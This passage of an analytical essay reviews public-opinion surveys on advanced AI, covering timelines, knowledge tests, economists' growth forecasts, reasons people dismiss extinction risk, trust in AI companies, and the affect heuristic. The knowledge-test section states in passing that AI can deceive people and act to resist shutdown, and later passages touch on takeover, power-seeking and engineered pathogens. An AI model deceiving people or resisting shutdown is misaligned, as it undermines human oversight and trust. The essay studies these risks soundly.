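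| Android Central, US, October 2025 | AI improves but never surpasses human intelligence | 61% likely |

### What people expect once they know the definition

Vague wording is less of a problem in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025, because it defined its terms for respondents first. "Expert-level AI" meant systems that work towards complicated goals on their own and match skilled human experts at many kinds of task, for example by running a research project from start to finish or managing a company's strategy. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks.

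Given these definitions, very few people said that Expert-level or Superhuman AI would never exist, according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). 49% expected Expert-level AI within two years, and 49% expected Superhuman AI within five. When asked separately how development would turn out, 75% expected somebody to develop Expert-level AI, while 15% thought something would prevent it. For Superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. The people who expected prevention didn't all doubt that such AI was possible, because the answers covered government action as well as technical limits.

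The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, didn't present the subject neutrally in its survey. In its descriptions, it told respondents that Google, OpenAI and other companies were working on Expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought the step from there to Superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. This gave people without a view of their own a reason to choose an early date. Respondents could also answer "Already exists", and those who chose it for Expert-level AI were probably picturing a very good chatbot, despite the definition.

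Still, outright disbelief looks too rare to explain most of the public's lack of concern. About a quarter of Americans were unconcerned about human survival when Quinnipiac asked a year later. Even if everyone who expected something to prevent Expert-level AI was unconcerned, they would account for only 15 of those 25 percentage points. The true figure must be smaller, since some of them presumably expect governments to step in because the danger is serious. Disbelief about Superhuman AI, or a belief that Expert-level AI is decades away, could explain more of the lack of concern. To find out, someone would have to publish data showing both when each respondent expects advanced AI and how concerned they are.

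The Swedish data come closer to doing this. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical method that sorts people by their pattern of answers, and found three groups. The largest, 47% of the sample, were optimists. Of these, 96% expected medical breakthroughs from AI and 60% expected better living standards, but only 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Another 42% of the sample were ambivalent. Most of them also expected medical breakthroughs, but 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence and 70% expected mass unemployment. The last 11% were sceptics, who expected few of the outcomes, good or bad. None of them thought AI would raise living standards, and only a third expected medical breakthroughs.

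People who were indifferent to AI made up only about a fifth of the two less worried groups. The rest expected AI to do a great deal of good. We can't tell whether they thought superintelligence was impossible or thought it could be controlled, because the question combined the two views.

### Does knowing more about AI make people more worried?

Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about AI by asking whether it could already do each of 16 things, would be able to within some number of years, or never would. Many knew that AI can recommend films and translate text, and that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to stop people from shutting it down.

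| | High (12–16 correct) | Moderate (8–11) | Low (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Somebody will develop Expert-level AI | 86% | 74% | 59% |
| Something will prevent it | 8% | 16% | 26% |
| Serious harm very likely without proper safeguards | 67% | 52% | 30% |
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop Expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

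The figures for serious harm are easy to misread as average probabilities. People rated the likelihood of "significant harm to humanity" from 0 to 100, and the 67%, 52% and 30% appear to be the shares who chose the top band, from 81 to 100. Weighting the groups by size supports this reading:

0.24 × 67 + 0.61 × 52 + 0.15 × 30 ≈ 52

That matches Bryson Gillette's statement that half of all adults thought such harm very likely.

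Low scorers were about two thirds as likely as high scorers to think somebody would develop Expert-level AI (59% against 86%), but less than half as likely to call serious harm very likely (30% against 67%). If doubt about the technology were the main reason they were unconcerned, we'd expect the wider gap to be over whether Expert-level AI will be developed. On this evidence, low scorers are somewhat more like Ben, who expects Expert-level AI but doubts that it's dangerous, than like Ann.

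But they don't look like people who have weighed up the risk and judged it small. Low scorers were also less impressed by the benefits, including cures for diseases, which almost every high scorer counted in favour of Expert-level AI. And they were more likely not to have thought about AI's long-term impact. This roughly fits a failure of imagination, but it also fits carelessness, because somebody who clicks through a survey without reading it will get a low score and give middling answers to everything else. Even among low scorers, 70% were concerned about AI's long-term impact on society.

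The test partly measured worry, so its results don't show that people worry more as they learn more. A person who already feared AI would tend to guess that it can deceive people and resist being shut down, and would be right both times. Two extra correct answers would raise a score of 10 to 12, moving that person from the moderate group to the high one. Worried people are also more likely to read about AI, and would learn the other answers that way.

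The high and low scorers also differed in age and education. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or over and just over half had been to college, whereas 36% of the low scorers were under 35 and 78% had no degree. Older people were also more cautious about developing Expert-level AI, and their caution might have nothing to do with what they know about it. Comparing people of the same age and education would help a little. A better test would be a randomised experiment that taught people the facts, like the experiments that give people timelines.

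People who said they knew a lot about AI were more likely to doubt that advanced AI is coming than people who scored high on the test. Among respondents who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 25% thought something would prevent Expert-level AI and 36% thought the same of Superhuman AI, compared with 8% and 15% of high scorers. Many self-rated experts also supported unrestricted AI development (46%), as did many people who worked in AI or machine learning (52%), people who used AI every day (39%) and low scorers on the test (39%).

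The Swedish survey, which relied on self-rated knowledge, had similar results. Swedes who said they knew a good deal about AI had nearly three times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics. Among Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, those who rated their knowledge higher tended to expect it later, though the correlation was weak (0.14).

Some self-declared experts probably overrate themselves. Others may understand today's systems well, including how often they fail, but not have read much about the dangers of future ones. Similarly, Field found that the actual experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. People who work in the industry also have a financial reason to want it to grow.

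None of this shows that daily users are less worried. In YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users of AI tools were more concerned about extinction than people who never used them. A keen user could support unrestricted development and still worry about extinction, like Carla, who thinks the gamble is worth taking.

### Expecting powerful AI and a normal economy

People can believe that advanced AI is coming and still expect life to go on much as before. Most economists seem to hold a version of this view. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey and wrote out their reasoning, and the researchers followed up with those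 whose forecasts contradicted each other.

All participants read three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it could do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robot taxis could drive anywhere a human can. In the rapid one, AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, finish years of research in months or days, and run robots that could help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a human.

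Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the closest match to reality. Economists on average gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. The public gave 41%, 41% and 18%. Superforecasters were the most doubtful, but they put only 45% on the slow scenario. So all five groups thought AI would probably advance a long way within about five years.

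They then forecast the economy, first overall and then on the assumption that each scenario came true. Karger and colleagues combined the AI company staff and policy researchers into a single group of AI experts. The median forecasts for annual growth in US GDP, which had recently averaged 2.4%, were:

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if progress is rapid |
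|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even if machines surpassed people at most kinds of work by 2030, the median economist expected growth two decades later to resemble the boom after the Second World War. Some writers on AI think growth could reach 30% a year. The economists expected more disruption to jobs. In this rapid scenario, they forecast that 55% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% now. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. But the economists also expected unemployment of only 6%, and thought Americans would be almost as satisfied with their lives as they are today.

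### Do economists disagree about the technology or its effects?

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people with different economic forecasts disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the total variation in economists' forecasts. Some variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty, and some comes from economists disagreeing with each other. Both kinds can concern how capable AI will become, or what will happen at a given level of capability. For GDP growth in 2030, the four parts were:

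| | What will happen at a given level of capability | How capable AI will become |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists | 16.1% | 0.3% |

About 98% of the disagreement (16.1 of 16.4 points) concerned consequences. The share was even higher for forecasts of the percentage of adults in the workforce in 2050, where 39.7 points concerned consequences and 0.2 did not. But uncertainty was far larger than disagreement for both outcomes, so most economists were less sure than their median forecasts suggest.

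Economists do disagree about AI's future abilities. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement barely changes their growth forecasts, because most of them think AI's capability has little effect on growth. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, and both expect it to raise growth from 2.6% to 3.3%. Their overall forecasts will differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

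The calculation probably understates disagreement about capability because it treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario. If one economist is sure of slow progress and another of moderate progress, it attributes the difference between their forecasts to disagreement about consequences. The median economist expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so raising the chance of slow progress from 17% to 60% would lower an overall forecast by about a quarter of a point. The middle half of economists' forecasts spanned a full point. Separating the two scenarios would therefore shift some of the disagreement to capability, but probably not most of it.

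Karger and colleagues also acknowledge the weakness that two people can picture different machines when they read the same scenario. The written reasons suggest this was a limited problem, since people who departed from the descriptions mostly made the same assumption, that thinking would progress faster than robotics.

### Is it a failure of imagination?

The economists had reasons for forecasts that may look unimaginative. The most common was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to show up in productivity figures, because firms had to rebuild factories and change how people worked. Economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Their forecast of 2.5% growth for the late 2020s was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared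 it with, so they hadn't simply ignored AI. They became less certain when they assumed rapid AI progress, as people should when they picture a world unlike their own. Some listed existential risk as a possible drag on GDP.

Doubt about 2030 is a reasoned view that adoption will be slow, because procurement and the courts would delay the use of even a machine that can do everything.

The same reasoning is weaker for 2050. By then, companies in the rapid scenario would have had twenty years to adopt machines that are better than people at most tasks and just as cheap, yet the median economist expected generative AI to assist with only 62% of working hours. Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to work out how to use it. An AI that surpasses human researchers and managers could do much of that work itself. The economists may have had other reasons to expect limited adoption, such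 as regulation or a public preference for human workers, but historical analogies alone don't explain why it would still be so limited after twenty years.

Respondents may also have relied too heavily on the past. The forecasting screen prominently displayed charts of historical data, and Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have anchored on them. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made almost the same economic forecasts. That would make sense if slow adoption limits AI's economic effects, but it would also happen if people raised their estimate of the technology without picturing what would follow from it. One way to find out would be to hide the charts from half the respondents, since considered forecasts should stay about the same without them.

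The public's forecasts are harder to defend as a judgement about adoption. They were close to the economists' forecasts, but more members of the public contradicted themselves from one forecast to another. People with similar forecasts can also still want different policies. For example, 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists, even though economists expected it to bring more people into the workforce than any other policy they considered.

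Expecting slow adoption is also a better reason to be calm about jobs than about existential risk. If a takeover depends on AI running most of the economy, slow adoption would delay it and give people more time to notice that something was wrong. Slow adoption offers much less protection against an engineered pathogen, because a small group with access to a capable enough system could design one before most businesses had adopted AI.

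## What reasons do unconcerned people give, and do they judge AI safe?

Few Americans doubt that advanced AI is coming, so most unconcerned people must have some other reason for being calm. In 2023, researchers surveyed 1,101 American adults for Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. They showed them a sentence from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, which called for the world to make the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside dangers "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Everyone said whether they agreed and briefly explained why. The researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and could count one explanation under several.

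| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | Low salience, sometimes a value difference |
| AI would not cause extinction | 23.4% | None |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Capability disbelief or low salience |
| Humans would control AI | 8.8% | Safety judgement |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Value difference or safety judgement |
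| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0% | Capability disbelief or safety judgement |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | None |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | Safety judgement |

Few of these people wrote that AI was safe. The answers closest to a safety judgement were about control, capability and physical bodies, and at most 14.4% of the people who disagreed gave one of these. No theme corresponds to a failure of imagination, because people can't report that they never pictured something.

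Two of the themes don't fit any of the explanations. The first is that AI would not cause extinction. People who wrote this were stating a conclusion, which they could have based on doubts about the technology, faith in human control or very little thought. Some of them feared other harms, such as governments using AI against their own citizens. The second theme is science fiction. Someone who says that worried people have watched too many films is explaining their fear, which doesn't show that they're wrong. Koçak and colleagues found a similar argument on Lex Fridman's podcast, where two speakers partly blamed a century of stories about robot takeovers for the fear of AI.

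### Objections to the statement and to the AI of 2023

The CAIS statement made it easy for people to bring up other priorities because it compared AI to nuclear war. Anyone who thought nuclear war was worse had a reason to disagree, even if they also worried about AI. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Rethink Priorities points out that people who objected to the comparison might still support action on AI. Many others named dangers that weren't in the statement, especially climate change.

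Younger people mentioned other priorities more often (43.3% of the younger half, compared with 27.8% of the older half). The median age of those who disagreed was only 30, and Rethink Priorities did not weight the answers to match the population, so this theme would probably be less common among American adults in general.

Ranking AI below climate change could reflect a lower probability, a later date or a difference in values, and short answers rarely reveal which. Rethink Priorities notes that "other priorities" and "not yet" often came up together, in 7.9% of answers. But that is about how often they would coincide if they had nothing to do with each other:

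0.36 × 0.216 ≈ 7.8%

So people who ranked other problems higher were no more likely than the rest to say that AI wasn't a threat yet.

Many of the "not yet" answers were about the weak AI systems of 2023. One person couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably. Another said that AI was just taking information and rewriting it. AI has improved a lot since then, so people who were calm for this reason should have become more worried. YouGov's polls show that worry rose among liberals but not among conservatives, who have seen the same progress. Conservatives either already had other reasons to be calm or found new ones.

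Better AI doesn't refute every version of the "not yet" argument. One respondent remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that nothing had happened in the 39 years since. This argument relies on a record of failed predictions rather than on the limits of current AI.

The reasoning also has a gap. Even if AI can't cause extinction today, people can safely leave the problem until later only if the danger will grow slowly or they can solve the problem quickly once it appears. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people stated neither assumption, although some may have had one in mind.

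People who thought humans would control AI mostly argued that a computer does what its programmers tell it. "Humans will always have the ability to program AI," one wrote. This is a misunderstanding, because developers train modern AI systems on data rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Another person argued that companies must have full control, since they had managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. A smaller number expected regulation to keep AI safe, which is a more reasonable hope.

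One of the clearest signs of a failure of imagination was also about control. A respondent who admitted not fully understanding AI couldn't see why people wouldn't just shut off the computer running it. Another asked how AI could wipe people out without a body. Nobody had described a mechanism to either of them, so they hadn't rejected the explanation, though they might have found it unconvincing.

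Some people thought AI was harmless because it has no feelings and so would have no reason to take over. This does not address Carlsmith's argument, because power can help a system achieve its objective even if the system feels nothing.

The answers about benefits show little sign of a difference in values. One person compared AI to nuclear weapons and wanted strict control, but still thought people should embrace it. Others denied any risk of extinction, or thought AI did more good than harm for now. Unlike Carla, none of the people Rethink Priorities quotes on benefits would accept a serious chance of extinction in return for them. Some people may hold that view but prefer not to state it so bluntly.

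Rethink Priorities warns that some of these reasons may be justifications that people came up with afterwards.

### What people have written since 2023

Later open-ended studies have surveyed more people but provide less information about those who are unconcerned. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults to rate AI's risks and benefits for society for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Those who gave a high or low rating also explained it in their own words. According to the chapter *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 57% rated the risks high and only 6% rated them low, too few for Pew to analyse their reasons.

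Among people who rated the risks high, 17% gave doubt that humans could control AI as their main reason. Eileen Yam of Pew told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that a notable share of the written answers mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Since so few people saw low risks, most of those who mentioned the films were probably worried, so science fiction may frighten more people than it reassures.

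In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, ran a far larger study, *What 81,000 people want from AI*. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and asked, among other things, how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. About 11% had no concerns. They tended to compare AI to electricity or the internet, or to trust that people would adapt to whatever problems it caused.

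This safety judgement differs from the ones in the 2023 study because it relies on society being able to recover from mistakes, not on AI obeying its programmers. That is sensible for electricity, which caused fires and deaths while people learned to use it safely. But humanity couldn't recover from an existential catastrophe, so it would have to adapt before one happened.

The share of users with no concerns about AI was 18% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 17% in both South and Central Asia, compared with 8% in North America and 9% in Western Europe. Anthropic suggests that people in poorer countries tend to see new technology as a way to become better off, and that AI may not have visibly affected their work yet. But everyone interviewed already used Claude, the interviewer was itself an AI, and it asked about their hopes before their fears, so the 11% is probably not a good guide to the general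 population. Having no concerns about AI is also much rarer than being unconcerned about extinction. Only 6.7% of the users raised existential risk.

### Who approves of development as it is?

Someone can reject the CAIS statement and still want AI companies to slow down, so wanting the companies to carry on is better evidence of considered approval. In Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute, 17% thought companies should develop Expert-level AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16% said the same of Superhuman AI. (The summary of the results gives just under one in ten for Expert-level AI, but the detailed breakdowns give 17%.) Most respondents wanted companies either to wait until they had confirmed they could make the technology safe and control it, or never to develop it (56% for Expert-level AI and 64% for Superhuman AI).

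The people who approved were younger and more often male than the public as a whole, and they had more contact with AI:

| | Approve for Expert-level AI | Approve for Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 64% | 66% |
| Aged 18–34 | 34% | 39% |
| Use AI tools daily | 40% | 42% |
| Work in technology | 20% | 22% |
| Say they have advanced or expert knowledge | 33% | 36% |
| Lean Republican | 45% | 47% |

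If approval came from knowing a lot about AI, people who did well on Bryson Gillette's test of AI's current abilities should have approved more often. They didn't. For Expert-level AI, 18% of high scorers approved and so did 21% of low scorers. For Superhuman AI, only 13% of high scorers approved, against 23% of low scorers. High scorers made up 24% of the sample, which means that few adults both scored high and approved:

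Expert-level AI: 0.24 × 18% ≈ 4% of adults

Superhuman AI: 0.24 × 13% ≈ 3% of adults

The test only roughly indicates whether someone has reached a considered judgement. It didn't cover the arguments about existential risk, and someone could think carefully about those while scoring badly on what AI can do today. Still, there don't seem to be many well-informed people who have looked at the present state of AI development and are happy with it.

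Approving also doesn't mean thinking that AI is safe. A person who expected no danger would approve, but so would Carla, who accepts the danger for the sake of the benefits. Those who approved were more likely than others to get their information from AI companies, and they wanted technology companies to decide how to develop AI. Yet for guidance on safety they trusted university researchers and technology journalists, and only those who approved of Superhuman AI also trusted the companies. This is slight evidence that even some of AI's keenest supporters want someone outside the companies to check that it is safe.

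### Feeling safe without trusting AI companies

The public as a whole trusts the companies even less. In September 2026, 74% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot, for a total of 24%, close to the 25% who were unconcerned about human survival. From these totals alone, the two groups could overlap almost completely or not at all.

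In a late 2025 YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans (Anthropic, 2026), only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about developing and using AI, while 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts.

A person who doesn't trust the companies could still think the technology itself is safe, like the respondents who believed that a program can only follow instructions. But few people seem to think that AI is harmless by nature. When Quinnipiac asked people whether human misuse or autonomous AI agents worried them more, just 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, though more might have said so if the pollsters had offered it as an answer.

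They could also expect somebody to restrain the companies. Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it important for the United States to set up guardrails for AI, and only 7% thought it unimportant. The remaining 2% had no opinion. So even if everyone in those last two groups was unconcerned about human survival, most unconcerned people must want guardrails:

25% − 7% − 2% = 16% of adults, and 16 ÷ 25 = 64% of the unconcerned

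At a minimum, nearly two thirds of unconcerned people don't think AI companies should operate without limits. Some may want guardrails only against scams or fake videos. But AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, which they probably wouldn't want just for protection against fake videos.

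People can want an off switch without expecting to get one. Feeling safe because the government will step in requires some confidence in the government, and only one in five voters trusts it to make decisions about AI. The public trusts independent experts more, but experts can't force a company to do anything unless a government gives them the power.

Distrust of AI leaders could even make people less concerned. The heads of several AI companies have warned that their technology might be dangerous, and someone who thinks they exaggerate to impress investors can dismiss the warnings as advertising. That person could consistently tell Quinnipiac that she has no trust in AI leaders and no concern about human survival. Pollsters could find out how common this view is by asking whether company leaders overstate or understate the danger.

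### How likely, and how bad?

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). The survey covered 18 harms that advanced AI might cause within "the next decade or two", ranging from a loss of privacy to human extinction. Respondents used separate sliders to rate each harm's likelihood, from 0% to 100%, and its impact on society, from negligible to catastrophic.

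Voters and experts both considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much more damaging. The existential risks were an unwanted world government run by AI, the collapse of civilisation, and extinction. Voters rated AI's harms as more likely and more damaging than experts did, and they also thought existential risks were more likely.

People who rank extinction below other dangers from AI generally do so because they think it's improbable. Someone who rated the impact of extinction as "minor" would have unusual values, but the average impact ratings were high, so there can't have been many such people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest using the likelihood and impact sliders to tell these cases apart, because people who disagree about likelihood need to discuss causes, while people who disagree about impact need to discuss effects.

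However, the averages include everyone, worried or not, so they could mask a few unconcerned people with unusual values. Because of the deadline, people could have given a low likelihood as easily because they expect a later timeline as because they believe AI is safe. Only 120 of about 8,000 invited experts accepted, and those with strong views may have been keener to take part.

Americans seemed to see less potential for harm in AI in 2018. The survey that asked them about high-level machine intelligence that year also had them rate 15 global risks. They gave "harmful consequences of AI" an average likelihood of 45%, tied for last with synthetic biology, and ranked its impact second from bottom. But "harmful consequences" could mean anything from a biased hiring program to extinction, so we can't tell from the low rating how bad people thought the worst outcome would be.

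### Weighing risks against benefits

People who see the same risk in AI can approve of the technology to different degrees because they expect different benefits. To measure perceived risks and benefits, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,100 German adults and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. Each person read 15 short scenarios, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do in ten years. They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad if it came true.

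Brauner and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, averaged them for each person, and calculated how well perceived risk and benefit predicted approval:

public approval = −3.6 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

expert approval = −10.1 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

The formula predicts 7 points more approval from a member of the public who sees 10 points more benefit in AI, and 3.6 points less from one who sees 10 points more risk. Benefit counts about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much as risk for experts.

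Experts also approved of AI more, with an average of −4.0 against −19.7 for the public. It would be natural to conclude that they approve more because they give risk less weight. But suppose the experts had seen AI as the public did, with an average risk of 34.7 and a benefit of −5.2. Their own formula would then give:

−10.1 − 0.20 × 34.7 + 0.62 × (−5.2) ≈ −20

That is almost exactly the public's score. So experts approved more on average because they saw less risk and more benefit, and the difference in weights contributed almost nothing. If the same is true within the public, people who approve of AI differ from everyone else mainly in what they expect it to do.

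Respondents may not have weighed risks against benefits, though. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used the same German data and found that perceived risk and benefit together explained about 96% of the variation in approval between scenarios. Approval had no clear connection with how likely people thought a scenario was. Careful weighing could produce such a close fit, but so could people answering every question from one overall feeling about a scenario.

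The public's average ratings for four of the scenarios make careful weighing look doubtful:

| In ten years | Likelihood | Personal risk | Good or bad, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −43.4 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18.1 | 57.2 | −45.8 |
| AI supervises our private life | 55.6 | 67.1 | −50.6 |
| Criminals misuse AI | 67.7 | 68.4 | −66.1 |

Respondents rated the destruction of humanity as less bad than AI supervising their private lives. They were told to assume that the scenario had come true, so its low likelihood should not have affected their ratings. Hardly anyone who pictured both outcomes would rate them in this order. Some respondents presumably thought the idea of humanity being destroyed was too silly to consider and chose a number near the middle of the scale.

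The experts gave the destruction of humanity a score of −80.8, but only about 25 of them would have seen that scenario. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick emotional reactions more than considered opinions. Most people finished the survey in about ten minutes.

### Seeing little risk in what one likes

Psychologists have known for decades that people who see large benefits in a technology tend to see small risks in it. In the German survey, the correlation between perceived risks and perceived benefits was −0.64 for the public and −0.30 for experts. The usual explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by how they feel about it. People who like nuclear power, for example, tend to think it is both useful and safe.

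Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, tested this in two ways. When they gave people less time to answer, judgements of risk and benefit became more strongly opposed, as we'd expect if people rely on feelings when they can't think things through. They also gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology, designed to make it seem more or less appealing. Information about one changed what people believed about the other, although they had learned nothing new about it.

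Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with larger samples and three technologies, and mostly got the same result. Telling people that a technology had large benefits made them think it less risky, but telling them that the benefits were small did not make them think it riskier. The paper also reports that the link between perceived benefit and perceived risk can depend on people's mood.

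The affect heuristic is particularly misleading for advanced AI, because the same abilities produce the benefits and the risks. A system that can design a cure for a new disease could probably also design the disease. Someone who hears about the cure should, if anything, raise their estimate of how much harm the system could do in the wrong hands, but the heuristic would lead them to lower it. They would sincerely judge the system safe, and could probably defend that judgement, but they would have reached it because they hoped for the cure.

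Some evidence suggests that a general feeling about AI affects what people worry about. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, asked people about 16 concerns, including lost jobs and plagiarism, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in their answers. In Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans, the 6% who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the public about each of 20 possible harms. If they judged each harm separately, we might expect their experience to make them more worried about at least a few.

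Anthropic attributes this to the outlook of early adopters of technology. The finding contrasts with YouGov's 2023 finding that frequent users were more concerned than others about extinction, perhaps because YouGov's frequent users were a broader group.

In Anthropic's results, Americans who weren't worried about people becoming dependent on AI seem to have been more dependent on it themselves. About a third of them said that losing access to it tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a fifth of those who were worried. The unworried group may like AI too much to see a problem, or they may see nothing wrong with relying on a useful tool, as people rely on electricity.

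However, people who like AI don't always think it is safe. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, therefore measures perceived benefits and risks separately, so that people can rate both high or both low. In Pew Research Center's survey of US adults, 25% saw high benefits in AI for society, and 15% saw both high benefits and high risks. So 60% of those who saw high benefits also saw high risks, compared with 57% of all adults.

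That comparison is a little too favourable, because the public includes people who weren't sure about either question. Among those who rated the benefits medium or low, the share who saw high risks was probably nearer two thirds, but the difference is still small. Most Americans who expect great benefits from AI are also afraid of it, so enthusiasm alone explains only a small part of why other people are calm.

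## How much of the disagreement is about values?

Even if everyone agreed on what advanced AI was likely to do, people could still disagree about whether to build it. Some might think extinction is far worse than any other disaster, and others only slightly worse. They might accept different levels of risk in return for new medicines or a lead over China, and a few might not mind if humanity ended. These are all differences in values, but not all of them would make a person unconcerned about AI risk.

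### How bad is extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the biggest difference was between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the death of the last 1% made the bigger difference, because humanity could recover from anything short of extinction.

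Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this question to 1,251 British and 855 American adults. They replaced the war with an unnamed catastrophe and had it kill 80% of people, so that recovery would seem more plausible. In a world of about 8 billion people, the two steps would cost:

no catastrophe → 80% die: 6.4 billion lives

80% die → everyone dies: 1.6 billion more lives

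For someone who counts only the deaths, going from no catastrophe to one that kills 80% of people should be four times as bad as going from 80% to 100%. But someone who also counts all the people who would never be born could easily find the second step worse. Schubert and colleagues say that such people consider extinction "uniquely bad".

They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the question:

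| Version | British adults who found extinction uniquely bad | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, and a reminder mentions the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

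These figures cover only people who ranked no catastrophe best and total extinction worst, which leaves out 8% to 22% of each group. Schubert and colleagues included the zebra and sterility scenarios to make people think less about victims. More people found extinction uniquely bad in those scenarios, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance. People who picture billions of deaths seem to concentrate on the dead and forget about the future.

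Few people find extinction uniquely bad unprompted, but this can't explain why anyone is calm about AI. Everyone in the table ranked extinction as the worst outcome. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% called it bad, and on average they felt strongly that it needed to be prevented (6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad matters more when they compare dangers. A person who counts only deaths has little reason to put AI ahead of a pandemic that would leave some survivors, while a person who counts the lost future has a very strong reason to.

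### New values or a newly imagined future?

The share of people who found extinction uniquely bad doubled with the reminder that humanity could recover if some people survived but would have no future if nobody did. The reminder contained almost no new information, and a few sentences are unlikely to have given people new values. More likely, they already cared about the long-term future but had not applied that value to an outcome they had not fully imagined, which is close to a failure of imagination.

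Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They gave Americans a list of possible reasons why extinction would be bad, and the most popular included the pain of the people dying, the loss of all human progress, and the duty to protect future generations. Many people, then, do value the future once somebody mentions it.

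However, the reminder told people in bold type to consider the long-term consequences, and some of them may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. Even after reading it, half of the British respondents and about 60% of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad. Some of them may have considered the future and decided that it mattered less than the people alive today. Schubert and colleagues doubt that the unprompted answers are well considered, partly because people who did better on a test of resisting their first impulse were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

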